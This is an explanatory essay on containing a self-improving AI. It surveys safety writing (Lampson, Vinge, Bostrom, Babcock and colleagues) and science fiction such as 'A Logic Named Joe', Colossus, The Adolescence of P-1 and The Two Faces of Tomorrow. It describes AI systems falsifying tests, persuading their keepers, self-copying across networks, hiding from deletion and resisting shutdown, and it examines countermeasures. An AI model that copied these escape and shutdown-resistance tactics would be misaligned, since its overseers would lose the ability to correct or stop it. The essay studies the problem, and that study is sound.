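# Containing a self-improving AI: the problem in science fiction and in AI safety writing

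## What is the containment problem?

The containment problem in AI safety arises when a team has built a program and has to test it before anyone relies on it. The team does not yet know how capable the program is. If it is more capable than they expected, they will learn this while it is already running on their machines and they are reading its output. Their precautions therefore have to hold against abilities that nobody had measured when the team chose them.

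Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, consider a program that matches people at most mental tasks. They expect that an unsafe program of this kind would have reason to falsify its tests, convince the researchers that it is safe and acquire more computing power. They call the barriers against this "containment". A laboratory can cut every network connection to the outside (an air gap), but they argue that this obvious barrier does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering. Containment therefore has to protect the testers' knowledge of the program as well as the outside world. A laboratory that protects only the outside world may end up releasing the program itself because of a false test result.

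The containment problem is whether people can limit what a self-improving AI system does to the world when it is connected to networks and may become more capable than its makers.

### The terms

Containment is any measure that limits an AI system's effect on the world without relying on its goals being good. This includes measures that people take outside the system, even after it has spread to other computers. Boxing, or confinement, is the kind of containment that puts barriers around the system itself, such as isolated hardware or a restriction on its output. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend.

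Either alignment or containment would be sufficient on its own if it were good enough. Babcock and colleagues want containment mainly to help with alignment. They grant that a program would need no container if it had learned human values and helped its makers find and fix its faults. But based on experience with other software, they think developers are very unlikely to get such a program right on the first attempt. Developers therefore need a container in which to test the faulty versions.

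The containment problem differs from most computer security problems because the system being contained may become more capable. An AI system self-improves when it helps make itself or its successors more capable, and this self-improvement is recursive when each gain speeds up the next. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to far surpass human ability in a short time. It would end in superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. A laboratory chooses precautions for the program it has at the start of a test, but a self-improving program may be quite different by the end.

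*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes confinement from containment in its glossary. It defines confinement as any restriction that people build into the AI system, including its hardware. Examples are a metal box that blocks radio emissions and software designed so that a program can only answer questions. Containment includes confinement as well as measures in the outside world. The paper's main example of an outside measure is "AI enforcement", in which one AI system stops another from gaining too much power.

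They count containment as having failed only when a superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to permit complete world domination. By that standard, containment would not have failed if a program copied itself into a university's network and the staff wiped it the next morning. The broader definition given above would count this as a failure, which makes it more useful for systems that exist or soon might.

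The same paper shows where containment stands among other defences. Barrett and Baum draw a fault tree, the kind of diagram that engineers use to work out which failures must coincide before, say, a nuclear plant has an accident. Six conditions must all hold before their catastrophe occurs:

- Self-improvement can in fact lead to superintelligence.
- Somebody builds the "seed AI" that starts the process.
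- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Containment has two layers in this tree. Takeoff limits hold back self-improvement so that no superintelligence arises, and further measures hold the superintelligence if one arises anyway. (Barrett and Baum join the two layers with an "or" in their text, but their own gloss, on which the system takes off and nothing then contains it, requires an "and".)

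Since all six conditions are necessary, preventing any one of them is enough, so either containment or safe goals would suffice. However, the model doesn't include probabilities, and the two safeguards are probably not independent. A system with good goals has little reason to try to escape, so containment is mainly tested by a system whose goals have already gone wrong, which also has the most to gain from escaping.

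Many writers ignore the distinction between inside and outside. Babcock and colleagues state that they use boxing, containment and confinement to mean the same thing. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom and Multicore, puts two of these words in its title and defines boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human contact. The loose usage matters when somebody claims that containment is impossible, because the argument often concerns only the box and doesn't address what the rest of the world might do after the box fails.

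### Where the problem came from

The word "confinement" comes from computer security. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is about ordinary programs rather than artificial minds. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on his own confidential data. The service might do its job badly, which would at least leave wrong results as evidence, or it might leak the data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing this leak the "confinement problem".

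He said a program would be confined if it kept no memory from one use to the next and called no other program. He called this total isolation, but also "quite impractical", because a program can hardly run without making requests to the operating system, and even innocent-looking requests can carry information. He sorted the routes out of confinement into storage that an outsider can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which were never meant to carry information. One covert channel is the program's effect on how busy the machine is. However small that effect, as long as it is not zero, a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

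Lampson proposed letting the customer specify in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, for example by slowing the program down. If enforcement was too burdensome, the customer could accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible, but he conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He offered his own list of examples only as the fullest he could think of.

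Writers on AI adopted this vocabulary, but they can't assume, as Lampson did, that the caller is a safe recipient. Lampson wanted a program that could pass information to nobody *except its caller*, whose secrets were at stake. When the program may be more intelligent than the caller, he becomes a weak point, since he reads what it writes and can act on it. Lampson's rules don't cover a program that persuades its caller to do something.

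The worry about machines cleverer than their owners predates Lampson's note. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing said that people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that the species should still feel greatly humbled. He mentioned the off switch only in passing and did not consider whether it would keep working.

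The statistician I. J. Good gave the worry its standard form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, causing an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article on Good's essay notes that people who quote the passage frequently drop this condition. They also tend to leave out his opening sentence, in which he says that human survival depends on building the machine early.

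The dropped condition is difficult to meet because Good hoped to learn from the machine how to control it. The machine would have to be docile before anybody knew how to keep it docile, and advice on control from a machine that was not docile would be of little use. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had put more weight on goals. He expected an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Giving machines such an aim is now called alignment. Neither passage describes confining a machine in a box.

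Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, rejected the idea of confining an ultraintelligent machine in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives events and older models of the future stop working. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought that people could use such machines safely by holding them within rules or physical confinement and examining their results. Vinge replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical".

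To support this, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the jailers. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's own time, he could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The advice matters as much as the speed, because it is what the jailers keep the prisoner for, and they cannot close this escape route without giving it up. *Technological Singularity* (1993), a magazine version published the same year, omits this part of the argument and says only that the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape".

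Vinge's analogy assumes that the prisoner is a person who wants to leave and understands his jailers, and that they take his advice. The difference in speed also hampers the prisoner somewhat, because a reply that takes the jailers minutes to write feels to him like years of waiting. None of this refutes Vinge, since one good message might be enough, but he asserts his conclusion more than he derives it. He also treats mere speed as the lesser case, which he calls "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind, and he asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

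Vinge had a separate argument against rules built into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human rivals would favour the more dangerous kind. The same objection would apply even to a box that never leaked.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy combined Lampson's idea of confinement with the fear of a superior machine. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he set out to formalise what the philosopher David Chalmers had called "leakproofing", and defined the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". He reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, then proposed a protocol for a more secure environment that would let people benefit from a superintelligence while confining it. He claimed only that the protocol "might delay" the harm. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called secure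 long-term confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Yampolskiy therefore shared some of Vinge's pessimism, even though he worked on ways to contain an AI. Babcock and colleagues quote Vinge's verdict and agree that containment is not a long-term answer, but they also provide guidelines for building containers.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

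Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the box as one part of a larger scheme for controlling AI. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, anyone who funds an AI project faces the familiar problem of getting the developers to do what the funder wants. The developers then face a similar problem with the AI, and Bostrom does not think they can solve it by observing how the system behaves. He turns to two kinds of methods, which a reference entry on the EA Forum not only names but defines. Capability control restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection restricts what it wants to do.

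Capability control includes boxing and other methods. *Incentive methods* arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, much as the prospect of punishment or social disapproval gives people a reason to cooperate. These methods work through the system's goals, but they count as capability control because they do not require those goals to be good. *Stunting* limits the system's faculties or the information it receives. *Tripwires* are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

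Bostrom treats all of these methods as temporary, partly because each makes the system less useful. A boxed system has to interact with somebody to be worth building, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. A stunted system may be too weak to help or still strong enough to be dangerous, and a capable one can infer a lot from a little information. The broader reason, according to a reader's summary of chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2020), is that nobody can restrain a superintelligence forever, so people must get it to adopt values that they can live with. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom holds that one set of methods or the other must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have an overwhelming advantage over people.

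The reading guide makes a point close to Vinge's, that boxing, stunting and tripwires only hold back a superintelligence temporarily, and someone less careful may meanwhile build an unconstrained one that overtakes it. The guide also raises the possibility that this is too gloomy, since a controlled system might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one with good goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. In that case, containment need not be permanent to be worthwhile, provided that people use the time.

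Others doubt that the problem is so hard to begin with. The guide quotes a review by Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to crude ways of pulling the plug, up to shutting down the power station. It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who regards unwanted behaviour as an engineering matter that people will correct by changing the program, and who thinks it highly improbable that a system would lock its makers out. Clegg and Kelly are not disputing what containment means. They disagree with Vinge and Bostrom about what such a system would be like and what people could still do about it, and most of that disagreement comes down to five assumptions:

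- A self-improving system would gain ability faster than people could notice and respond.
- A system with almost any goal would have a motive to leave its box or to resist shutdown.
- Engineers can seal a box so that nothing gets out except what they intend.
- The people who guard the box will keep to their instructions, whatever the system tells them or offers them.
- An off switch will still work after the system has spread over many computers.

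## How does science fiction imagine a computer spreading beyond control?

Turing's idea of controlling thinking machines by turning off the power assumes that people would be willing to do it. Five years earlier, Leinster (1946) had questioned this in the science fiction story *A Logic Named Joe*, which imagines a country unwilling to switch off a computer network even while it helps people rob and poison one another. Over the next three decades, Arthur C. Clarke, D. F. Jones, David Gerrold and Thomas J. Ryan also wrote about machines that escape their makers' control, but they disagreed about what would prevent people from stopping one.

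### A home computer that answers any question

Will F. Jenkins published his story in the magazine *Astounding* under the pen name Murray Leinster. In the story, nearly every home has a "logic", a screen with a keyboard. Each logic connects to a "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts, and the tanks connect to one another across the country. People use their logics to make calls, watch programmes, keep accounts and look things up. In *Computers in Fiction*, Franklin (2000) credits Leinster with accurately anticipating how computers would look and function in the 1990s.

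Joe is a logic that leaves the assembly line with a defect too small for the factory's gauges to measure, and the defect makes him an individual. He still passes the regular tests. The narrator, a maintenance man, wonders whether Joe had worked out that the company would scrap him if he seemed different from other logics. Some seventy years later, Babcock and colleagues gave a similar reason for expecting an unsafe program to falsify its tests. Leinster never confirms the narrator's guess, though, and Joe bears nobody any ill will. He only wants to do his job well, and he notices that logics could do a lot more for people than they do.

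The family that owns Joe goes out one Sunday and leaves him switched on. He explores the tank and rearranges its relays so that every logic offers to tell people how to do whatever they want. He also blocks the censor circuits, which stopped logics from answering forbidden questions, because they interfere with the service. A drunk learns how to sober up at once, a boy gets the design of a counterfeiting machine, and a man who asks as a joke how to get rid of his wife gets a method of murder that is unlikely to be detected. There are fifty-four more robberies than usual in the next twenty-four hours. By Monday the technicians are struggling to stop circuits that shift money from bank to bank, and a gang of self-styled superior men is asking what weapons would let it take over.

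The technicians at the tank try to block the worst answers one subject at a time, starting with high explosives. Ducky tells them to shut down the whole tank. One replies that it does the computing for every business office, distributes 94 per cent of broadcast programmes and handles every personal call. "Logics *are* civilization!" he says, and without them people would have to go back to a way of life they have forgotten how to run.

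Joe has an off switch that works. On Sunday evening the father of the family turned Joe off, unaware that this would immediately stop the new service on every screen. His children turned Joe on again the next morning. Nobody knew that a single logic was causing the trouble, so the technicians fought it at the tank, which was too important to switch off.

Ducky eventually realises that only a logic could have arranged the relays. He asks a public logic how to get hold of the exceptional one, and the address appears on the screen. He drives there, tells the children that their machine is about to break down, leaves them a replacement and puts Joe in his own cellar.

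Ducky's plan works because Joe is one machine in one place, logics cannot lie, and Joe neither resists nor copies himself. It would probably have failed if any one of these had been different. The ending is also less secure than Ducky suggests when he boasts of having saved civilisation. He won't return Joe to the company, which might reuse the defective part, but he doesn't destroy Joe either. He keeps thinking about the money Joe could make him, and about asking Joe how an old man can avoid growing older.

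### A telephone network that wakes up

Nobody in Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" sets out to build a mind. Engineers link the world's telephone systems through satellites, and a technical crew then discusses the strange things that have been happening since. The network has come alive. (The story appeared in *Playboy*. The SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry dates it to January 1964, while the SF Encyclopedia's *AI* entry gives January 1965.)

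Clarke's machine grows only because telephone exchanges are connected. The engineers don't make any single exchange more intelligent, but the network gains abilities that none of the exchanges had. The encyclopedia's entry on AI calls this an "emergent phenomenon" of sufficiently complex data-processing systems and cites Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) as a classic example. In that story, linking all the computers in the universe creates something alarmingly greater than their sum.

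The attempt to disconnect the network comes too late. Clarke's engineers are in a worse position than Ducky because they have no faulty machine to carry away. Each telephone exchange is ordinary, and the mind exists only because the exchanges are joined. To get rid of it, people would have to undo the connection that the engineers have just made and that the world presumably wanted. The engineers also have no warning. Leinster's technicians know that the logics are misbehaving, but Clarke's engineers first have to work out from scattered oddities that there is anything to disconnect.

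According to the SF Encyclopedia, the story was one of the things that got Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, thinking about a worldwide computer network.

### A defence computer that nobody can interfere with

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the makers deliberately build a computer with no off switch. The SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* entry describes it as a master computer that the scientist Charles Forbin helped to create to coordinate all the defences of the western world. Its makers seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that nobody can tamper with it. This precaution is reasonable in a cold war, because an enemy who could switch the computer off could disarm the country. The President gives it full control of the missiles and announces that he has secured peace.

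Colossus soon processes data over 100 times faster than Forbin's team had anticipated, according to a synopsis on the book site Risingshadow. Then it reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, called Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. The publisher's description from Hachette Australia emphasizes the word "asks", because the computer Forbin built should not have been able to ask for anything. SFFWorld's review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, recounts that the two machines exchange information and begin to develop mathematics beyond anything people know.

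When the two governments cut the link in alarm, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. Forbin and his colleagues can't reach Colossus, because they designed it so that nobody could. They also can't safely act against it in any other way, because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Either obstacle alone might have been manageable. People could ignore a sealed computer that had no missiles, and soldiers who moved quickly enough could storm an armed one in an ordinary building.

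The film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, follows this outline. The SF Encyclopedia dates it to 1969, while Franklin dates it to 1970. In the encyclopedia's entry on the film, the President praises the computer as the perfect defence system, and it then ignores all commands. The praise and the disobedience are compatible, because a defence system that obeyed every later command could be controlled by anyone who managed to issue one.

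Jones wrote two sequels that, according to the SF Encyclopedia, dilute the warning. EBSCO's summary of *The Colossus Trilogy* ends with Colossus set to remain humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

### Programs that spread over other people's computers

Joe and Colossus stay where people installed them but control equipment elsewhere. In the 1970s, novelists began to imagine programs that could move from one computer to another.

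David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972, revised in 1988) is about a self-aware computer whose owners are considering switching him off. The switch would work, so HARLIE has to persuade them not to use it. The novel also includes a computer virus that lets one machine use other machines' processing power. The SF Encyclopedia calls the book enjoyable but "technologically unsophisticated".

Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is mainly about the spread of a program. Its protagonist, Gregory Burgess, is a student at the University of Waterloo who becomes obsessed with the university's mainframe. In 1974 he writes a program that follows communication links to other computers and tries to take them over. The program copies itself and everything it has learned onto each computer it takes over. It also records its failures and adjusts its later attempts.

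The first version fails, and the university expels Burgess. He rents time on commercial computers and adds features that help the program avoid detection. According to Kirkus Reviews (1977), the new version takes over 114 systems on its first day. Burgess gets scared and sends a second program to shut it down. When P-1 stops responding to him, he concludes that the shutdown worked.

P-1 has survived Burgess's attempt to delete it and has only stopped answering him. Three years later it contacts him at work, in fluent English, and tells him that it runs on some 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States. Burgess had treated silence as proof of deletion, even though he had just taught the program to hide. His only way to find out about surviving copies was through the program he was trying to delete.

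P-1 has already spread everywhere, but it has learned that power failures and people are both dangerous to it. It gives Burgess money to develop a new kind of memory that would let the entire program fit in one place. It also wants Pi-Delta, a secret government computer in a secure facility that can sustain itself for long periods. The facility would give P-1 roughly the protection that the makers of Colossus gave their machine from the start. Pi-Delta's security procedures prevent P-1 from taking control directly, which makes them the most successful containment in the novel. They stop working when Burgess and a colleague, under threat of arrest, go to the facility and persuade P-1 to become its security monitor.

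P-1 then kills a Navy investigator it considers dangerous by falsifying the screen a flight controller is using to direct his plane. The military decides that the program is unstable and attacks the building. Soldiers destroy the antennas when P-1 tries to leave by microwave link, and P-1 is persuaded to let the assault succeed in order to save lives. But the soldiers kill Burgess when he tries to protect it, and P-1 sets off explosives that destroy the whole place. Some months later, Burgess's widow types the program's name at a terminal in Waterloo and gets a reply.

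In *Fiction->History*, a contributor to an internet history mailing list recalls finding the novel's plot far-fetched in 1977, because the mainframe operating system the contributor knew best would have resisted such a program. The least believable part was the many system administrators who never cross-checked anything and approved bills without thinking. The complaint is fair, but P-1's survival depends on their carelessness. A program that takes over 20,000 computers uses time and memory that somebody pays for, so P-1 stays hidden only as long as nobody compares the bills with the work they were supposed to cover.

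### Dependence, design and dispersal

The stories contain three different explanations of why containment fails, and they call for different remedies.

When people depend on a machine, switching it off can do too much harm, even if the off switch works. This worry is older than electronic computers. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), as Franklin describes it, a global machine looks after nearly every human need, and civilisation ends when it breaks down. Franklin adds that such fiction was commonplace by the 1930s. Leinster changed the problem by having the machine work too well. His technicians must choose between the harm the logics are doing and the harm of losing them, and they leave the logics on. Businesses and households had become dependent over many years as they gave up older ways of doing things, so Joe did not have to arrange this or even know about it.

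The story also shows that dependence protects a harmful system only when people cannot separate it from the service they need. People depend on the network but not on Joe, so once Ducky knows which machine is responsible, he can replace it with another logic and the network keeps running. Clarke's telephone network is the harder case, because there the harmful system is the service itself. A society could prepare for either case by keeping some older method in use, but it would have to pay for that method during all the years when nothing went wrong.

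The designers of Colossus foresee that someone might want to stop it, but they assume that person will be an enemy, so they make stopping it impossible. Their barrier is the reverse of an AI box, since it protects the machine from people. Better engineering, such as a thicker wall or a more reliable power supply, would only have put the controls further out of Forbin's reach. The designers needed to keep a way in before the President handed over the missiles, and to accept that an enemy might find it.

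Switching off one computer does not stop a program that has spread to thousands. If an operation against P-1 wiped 99.9 per cent of its 20,000 computers, twenty copies would remain, each holding what the program had learned. P-1 had started with far less when it spread to 114 systems on its first day. Anyone trying to eliminate it would have to reach every copy before the survivors could spread again, and know that they had done so. Burgess's attempt fails on both counts.

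But dispersal also carries risks for the program. In Ryan's novel, P-1 lives on machines that belong to other people, who can cut the power or notice that something is wrong. It therefore wants to move into one secure facility, but the move gives the army a target. The assault ends with P-1 blowing up the facility and everything in it. If the reply on the terminal is what it seems, though, P-1 had left part of itself on other computers when it moved in.

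The three explanations can also combine. A dispersed program is harder to remove if every computer it occupies is doing work people need, and a sealed machine is more dangerous if its owners rely on it for defence. P-1 has some of each, since it is widely spread, wants a fortified home and makes itself useful as a guard.

Late discovery makes all of these cases worse. Leinster's technicians don't know where to look, Clarke's engineers don't know what they have made, and Burgess believes his program is dead. Forbin is the exception, since Colossus makes its requests and threats openly, but by then he has already given up the means to refuse them.

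### Where the extra intelligence comes from

The stories explain why people fail to stop the machine far more carefully than they explain how it became so capable. According to the SF Encyclopedia, early science fiction tended to assume that intelligence would follow naturally once somebody had solved the engineering problems of building a computer. All five works rely on some version of this assumption, to differing degrees.

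Joe, the computer in Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", does not become more intelligent during the story, although the Computer History Museum describes his malfunction as one that lets him "optimize his own operations". He rearranges the tank, where the data is stored, and produces his astonishing answers by combining facts that people had already put there. Leinster never explains how a tiny change in the dimensions of a part gives a machine ambition, and nobody in the story finds out which part it was.

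In Clarke's story, a mind appears once enough exchanges are joined. A large network might behave in ways its designers had not expected, but unexpected behaviour is a long way from having purposes, and Clarke assumes that one leads to the other. Jones makes a similar leap with speed. A computer that runs a hundred times faster than expected will finish its calculations sooner, but that doesn't explain why it would start to want a conversation with its Soviet counterpart, or why two computers built for defence would invent new mathematics when joined.

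Ryan offers the most explanation, but it doesn't account for all of P-1's abilities. P-1 first gets better at breaking into computers through feedback. It tries to enter a computer, learns from the result, and passes on what it has learned to the next copy, which then has a better chance and more memory to work with. P-1 later explains that its drives to find resources and avoid detection were similar enough to hunger and fear to make it self-aware once it had enough storage. It can then hold conversations, judge character and plan years ahead, none of which follows from practice at breaking in. The magazine *BYTE* later complained that Ryan expected too much of 1970s mainframes, and suggested that he should have set the novel in the 1990s with imaginary future machines. By P-1's own count, its 20,000 computers have 5,800 megabytes of memory between them, or about 0.3 megabytes each.

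P-1 also only partly carries out the process that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine designs a better machine. It chooses the memory it wants and finds the money, but human engineers have to build the memory. The work takes time, and the engineers could refuse to do it, though they do not.

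## What means of containment does science fiction plan in advance?

Burgess, the student who writes P-1, has no plan for a program that stops obeying him. Frank Herbert, James P. Hogan, Vernor Vinge, William Gibson and Alex Garland instead imagined people who knew that a thinking machine might be dangerous and took precautions, including distance, a staged shutdown, a closed network, a police force and a locked house. Each precaution depends on an assumption about the machine or the people around it, and in most of these stories the assumption is wrong.

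### Building the machine far from Earth

Herbert's *Destination: Void* appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in 1965 as "Do I Wake or Dream?" and as a book in 1966. Before the story begins, researchers created an artificial consciousness on an island in Puget Sound. They sent the message "Rogue consciousness!", slaughter followed, and the island vanished. Their successors run the project from the Moon and make each new attempt aboard a spaceship.

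The crew of the seventh ship are clones. The project's directors have raised them in isolation to believe they will colonise a planet of Tau Ceti, a star with no habitable planet. A disembodied human brain runs the ship, with two more in reserve, and all three break down as the directors intended. The surviving crew must then build an artificial consciousness or lose the ship. They also know that if they turn back, they will receive an order to destroy the ship. The chaplain-psychiatrist, Raja Flattery, knows the real purpose of the voyage and that six earlier ships have failed.

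If the machine goes wrong, the directors expect to lose a ship rather than an island. But they also want desperation to push the crew into a breakthrough, which weakens the safeguard. The crew are best placed to stop the machine, but they need it to keep themselves alive, so they will want to finish it and have very little reason to switch it off. Distance also doesn't isolate the ship completely, because the crew need a radio to receive an order to self-destruct, and a persuasive machine could use that radio too.

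Herbert doesn't test either weakness for long, because the seventh attempt produces a mind that can manipulate space and time. This mind, which he and Bill Ransom call Ship in the sequel *The Jesus Incident* (1979), carries the crew across space in an instant and demands that they decide how to worship it. Distance could protect Earth only if the machine had to travel like anything else. No engineer could plan for a machine that escapes this limit, so the ending gives little idea of how well a remote laboratory would hold a more ordinary one.

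### Attacking the machine to see whether people can still switch it off

Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), reprinted in *Cyber Rogues* (2015), comes closer than the other stories to a containment experiment. In the middle of the twenty-first century, a computer network called TITAN manages much of the world. *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, an essay on Daily Kos, recounts the accident that starts the plot. A survey crew on the Moon asks TITAN what resources are available for reshaping some ground. TITAN, which has recently received routines that let it teach itself, instead does the job in a way that nearly kills people. Nobody had foreseen this or can say what it might do next. If the network's managers keep upgrading it, they risk worse accidents, but if they stop, it will struggle as its work grows more complex.

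The computer scientist Raymond Dyer remembers a space station that biologists used for research too dangerous to do on Earth. In the Baen Books edition, he proposes taking over a space colony, miles across with towns, farms and industry, and letting a computer more advanced than TITAN run it. He is sure that nothing that happens there could affect the system on Earth.

His colleague Hoestler objects that they might wait for years without the computer developing any drive to survive, and that even then they would not have shown that TITAN never could. They already assume that TITAN might develop such a drive, and they need to know what it could do if it did. Dyer proposes building the drive into the computer from the start and then attacking the computer.

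If people can beat a computer that they have programmed to survive and deliberately provoked, they can probably beat an equally capable one that became hostile by accident. If they lose, they learn that such a computer could win, but not whether TITAN would ever become one. The planners decide beforehand that a loss would still rule out the upgrade, since nobody can guarantee that TITAN will never acquire a drive to survive. That seems reasonable for a network that runs the whole planet.

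The computer on the colony Janus is named Spartacus, after the leader of the Roman slave revolt. A researcher named Kim writes the code for its survival instinct, and in chapter seventeen of the Baen Books edition she shows Dyer a trial on a laboratory computer. She has given the computer high-priority and low-priority tasks, along with an instinct to carry out the low-priority ones. The instinct grows stronger each time the computer fails to serve a low-priority task. After twenty hours the computer has reversed the order of priorities and ignores the commands that should override everything else. Dyer types an instruction to abort, which has no effect, and Kim then stops the computer by flipping a switch.

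The switch works because this computer knows nothing about switches and cannot defend itself. The planners could turn Spartacus off just as easily on the first day, but they would learn very little. They want to see how its defences develop, so they have to switch parts of it off and on until it starts looking for a way to stop the interruptions. Hogan compares it to a dog with an itch. On Earth, an ordinary power cut might have the same effect on a system that had come to care about staying on.

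The planners also give Spartacus repair drones. In a laboratory scene in the Baen Books edition, Frank Wescott, a programmer who thinks the project is a waste of money, tries to stop a small machine tool from making parts while drones repair it. He pulls out components, disconnects cables and throws one in the bin, removes the drive motor, and finally takes an axe to the data line. The drones repair everything, and when he tries to jam their radio signals, the supervising computer changes frequency faster than he can follow. He stops the machine tool only by deactivating that computer. On a network the size of TITAN, one of thousands of other computers could have taken over its work.

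Wescott had argued that no machine can stop a person from unplugging it if its power runs through a manual switch. The demonstration doesn't refute him, but it shows that he also has to know which computer to turn off, reach it, and keep anything else from replacing it or turning it back on.

The shutdown plan, which Melvin Krantz of the space administration presents to military officers in another chapter of the Baen Books edition, tries to meet all of these conditions. Spartacus depends on a few central processors. Without them it would go into a kind of sleep, while the simpler machinery of Janus kept working. Krantz expects the contest to go through up to five stages:

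1. People cut the power to a central processor electronically. Spartacus will almost certainly find another route for the current.
2. They open a manual switch through which all of that processor's power must pass. Spartacus can't get around this by changing its own connections, but its drones might build a bypass.
3. They tear out the bypass, repeatedly if necessary. Krantz is sure that a few thousand people can dismantle a system faster than drones can rebuild it.
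4. If Spartacus keeps people away from the switches, they force their way in with weapons and with drones designed to destroy other drones.
5. They shut down the solar power plant that supplies Spartacus and all the equipment it controls. A separate fusion plant, with manual controls and a few ordinary computers, keeps the life support running.

People win if they regain control at any of these stages, because engineers could build similar protections into TITAN. Needing any further measure counts as a loss, even if they go on to destroy Spartacus. The remaining fallbacks are meant only to save the people on board. Spaceships standing by would fire missiles at the station's solar receivers, automatically if they lost contact with Janus. If that failed, everyone would evacuate through sealed tubes with manually controlled lifts.

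Deciding in advance what counts as defeat makes it harder for Krantz and his colleagues to call a narrow escape a success. The separate fusion plant is also a good idea because it spares Krantz the choice that Leinster's technicians faced.

But the experiment may not tell the planners as much about Earth as they hope. Janus has a handful of central processors in known locations. Wescott's demonstration suggests that TITAN could shift its work among thousands of computers, so its managers would have to redesign it before they could copy most of Krantz's plan. Even a win on Janus would reassure them only about systems about as capable as Spartacus. Krantz himself claims only that people would be safe for quite a few years.

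The method also helps to produce the danger it is supposed to measure, because Spartacus learns more about how people cut the power every time they demonstrate that they can. Kim asks Dyer why anyone would create an enemy and then make bombs for it to throw at them. He replies that this is how they will find out, and that they have taken out plenty of insurance. But the insurance covers only moves that the planners have thought of, and Krantz finds some of those hard to take seriously. He thinks there is only a remote chance that Spartacus will even come to see people as adversaries, and he is irritated when a colonel asks what happens if it attacks. A LibraryThing reviewer of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* complains that the planners expect far too little of Spartacus and wonders whether they ever read science fiction.

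The public doesn't know about the experiment, so outsiders can't question its design. Dyer doubts that the government can take over an entire space colony for a secret purpose without attracting attention. Then, in the Baen Books text, news reports begin to say that a sister station has faults requiring an elaborate programme of modifications.

Once the provocations begin, the conflict escalates and people die. According to the LibraryThing review, a final assault by the station's general saves lives but fails in its main objective. By then the only plan left is a nuclear explosion aboard Janus, which Krantz's briefing never mentioned. Spartacus comes to recognise the humans as fellow intelligences, the explosion is postponed, and the two sides make peace.

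By the planners' own rules, people have lost. They survive because Spartacus changes its mind about them, which nobody had planned for. In terms of Barrett and Baum's fault tree, containment fails on Janus, but the system arrives at safe goals by itself. Hogan prepares somewhat for this change. The reviewer points out that an earlier program, Hector, protects his dog in a simulated world, which hints that such systems might come to care about others. But the planners did not rely on that hint, and the Daily Kos essay says the happy ending comes against nearly impossible odds. The novel is not evidence that provoking a machine is a good way to make it friendly.

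### Opening an old archive on a closed network

In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the dangerous system is very old and appears dormant. The novel is set in a galaxy where the laws of physics allow minds far beyond the human level only in the outermost region. Human researchers set up a laboratory just inside that region to explore an archive that has lain there for billions of years. They know that such places can be dangerous, so they work on a local network, separate from the one that connects the galaxy's civilisations.

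The researchers in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* assume that an archive is only information and can do nothing until somebody decides to use it. But their archive contains instructions. They build the equipment it describes and run the programs it supplies, which revives a hostile superintelligence later known as the Blight. The researchers are inside the isolation with the archive, so the Blight can reach them without breaking out. Lampson's rules for confinement similarly left the caller exposed.

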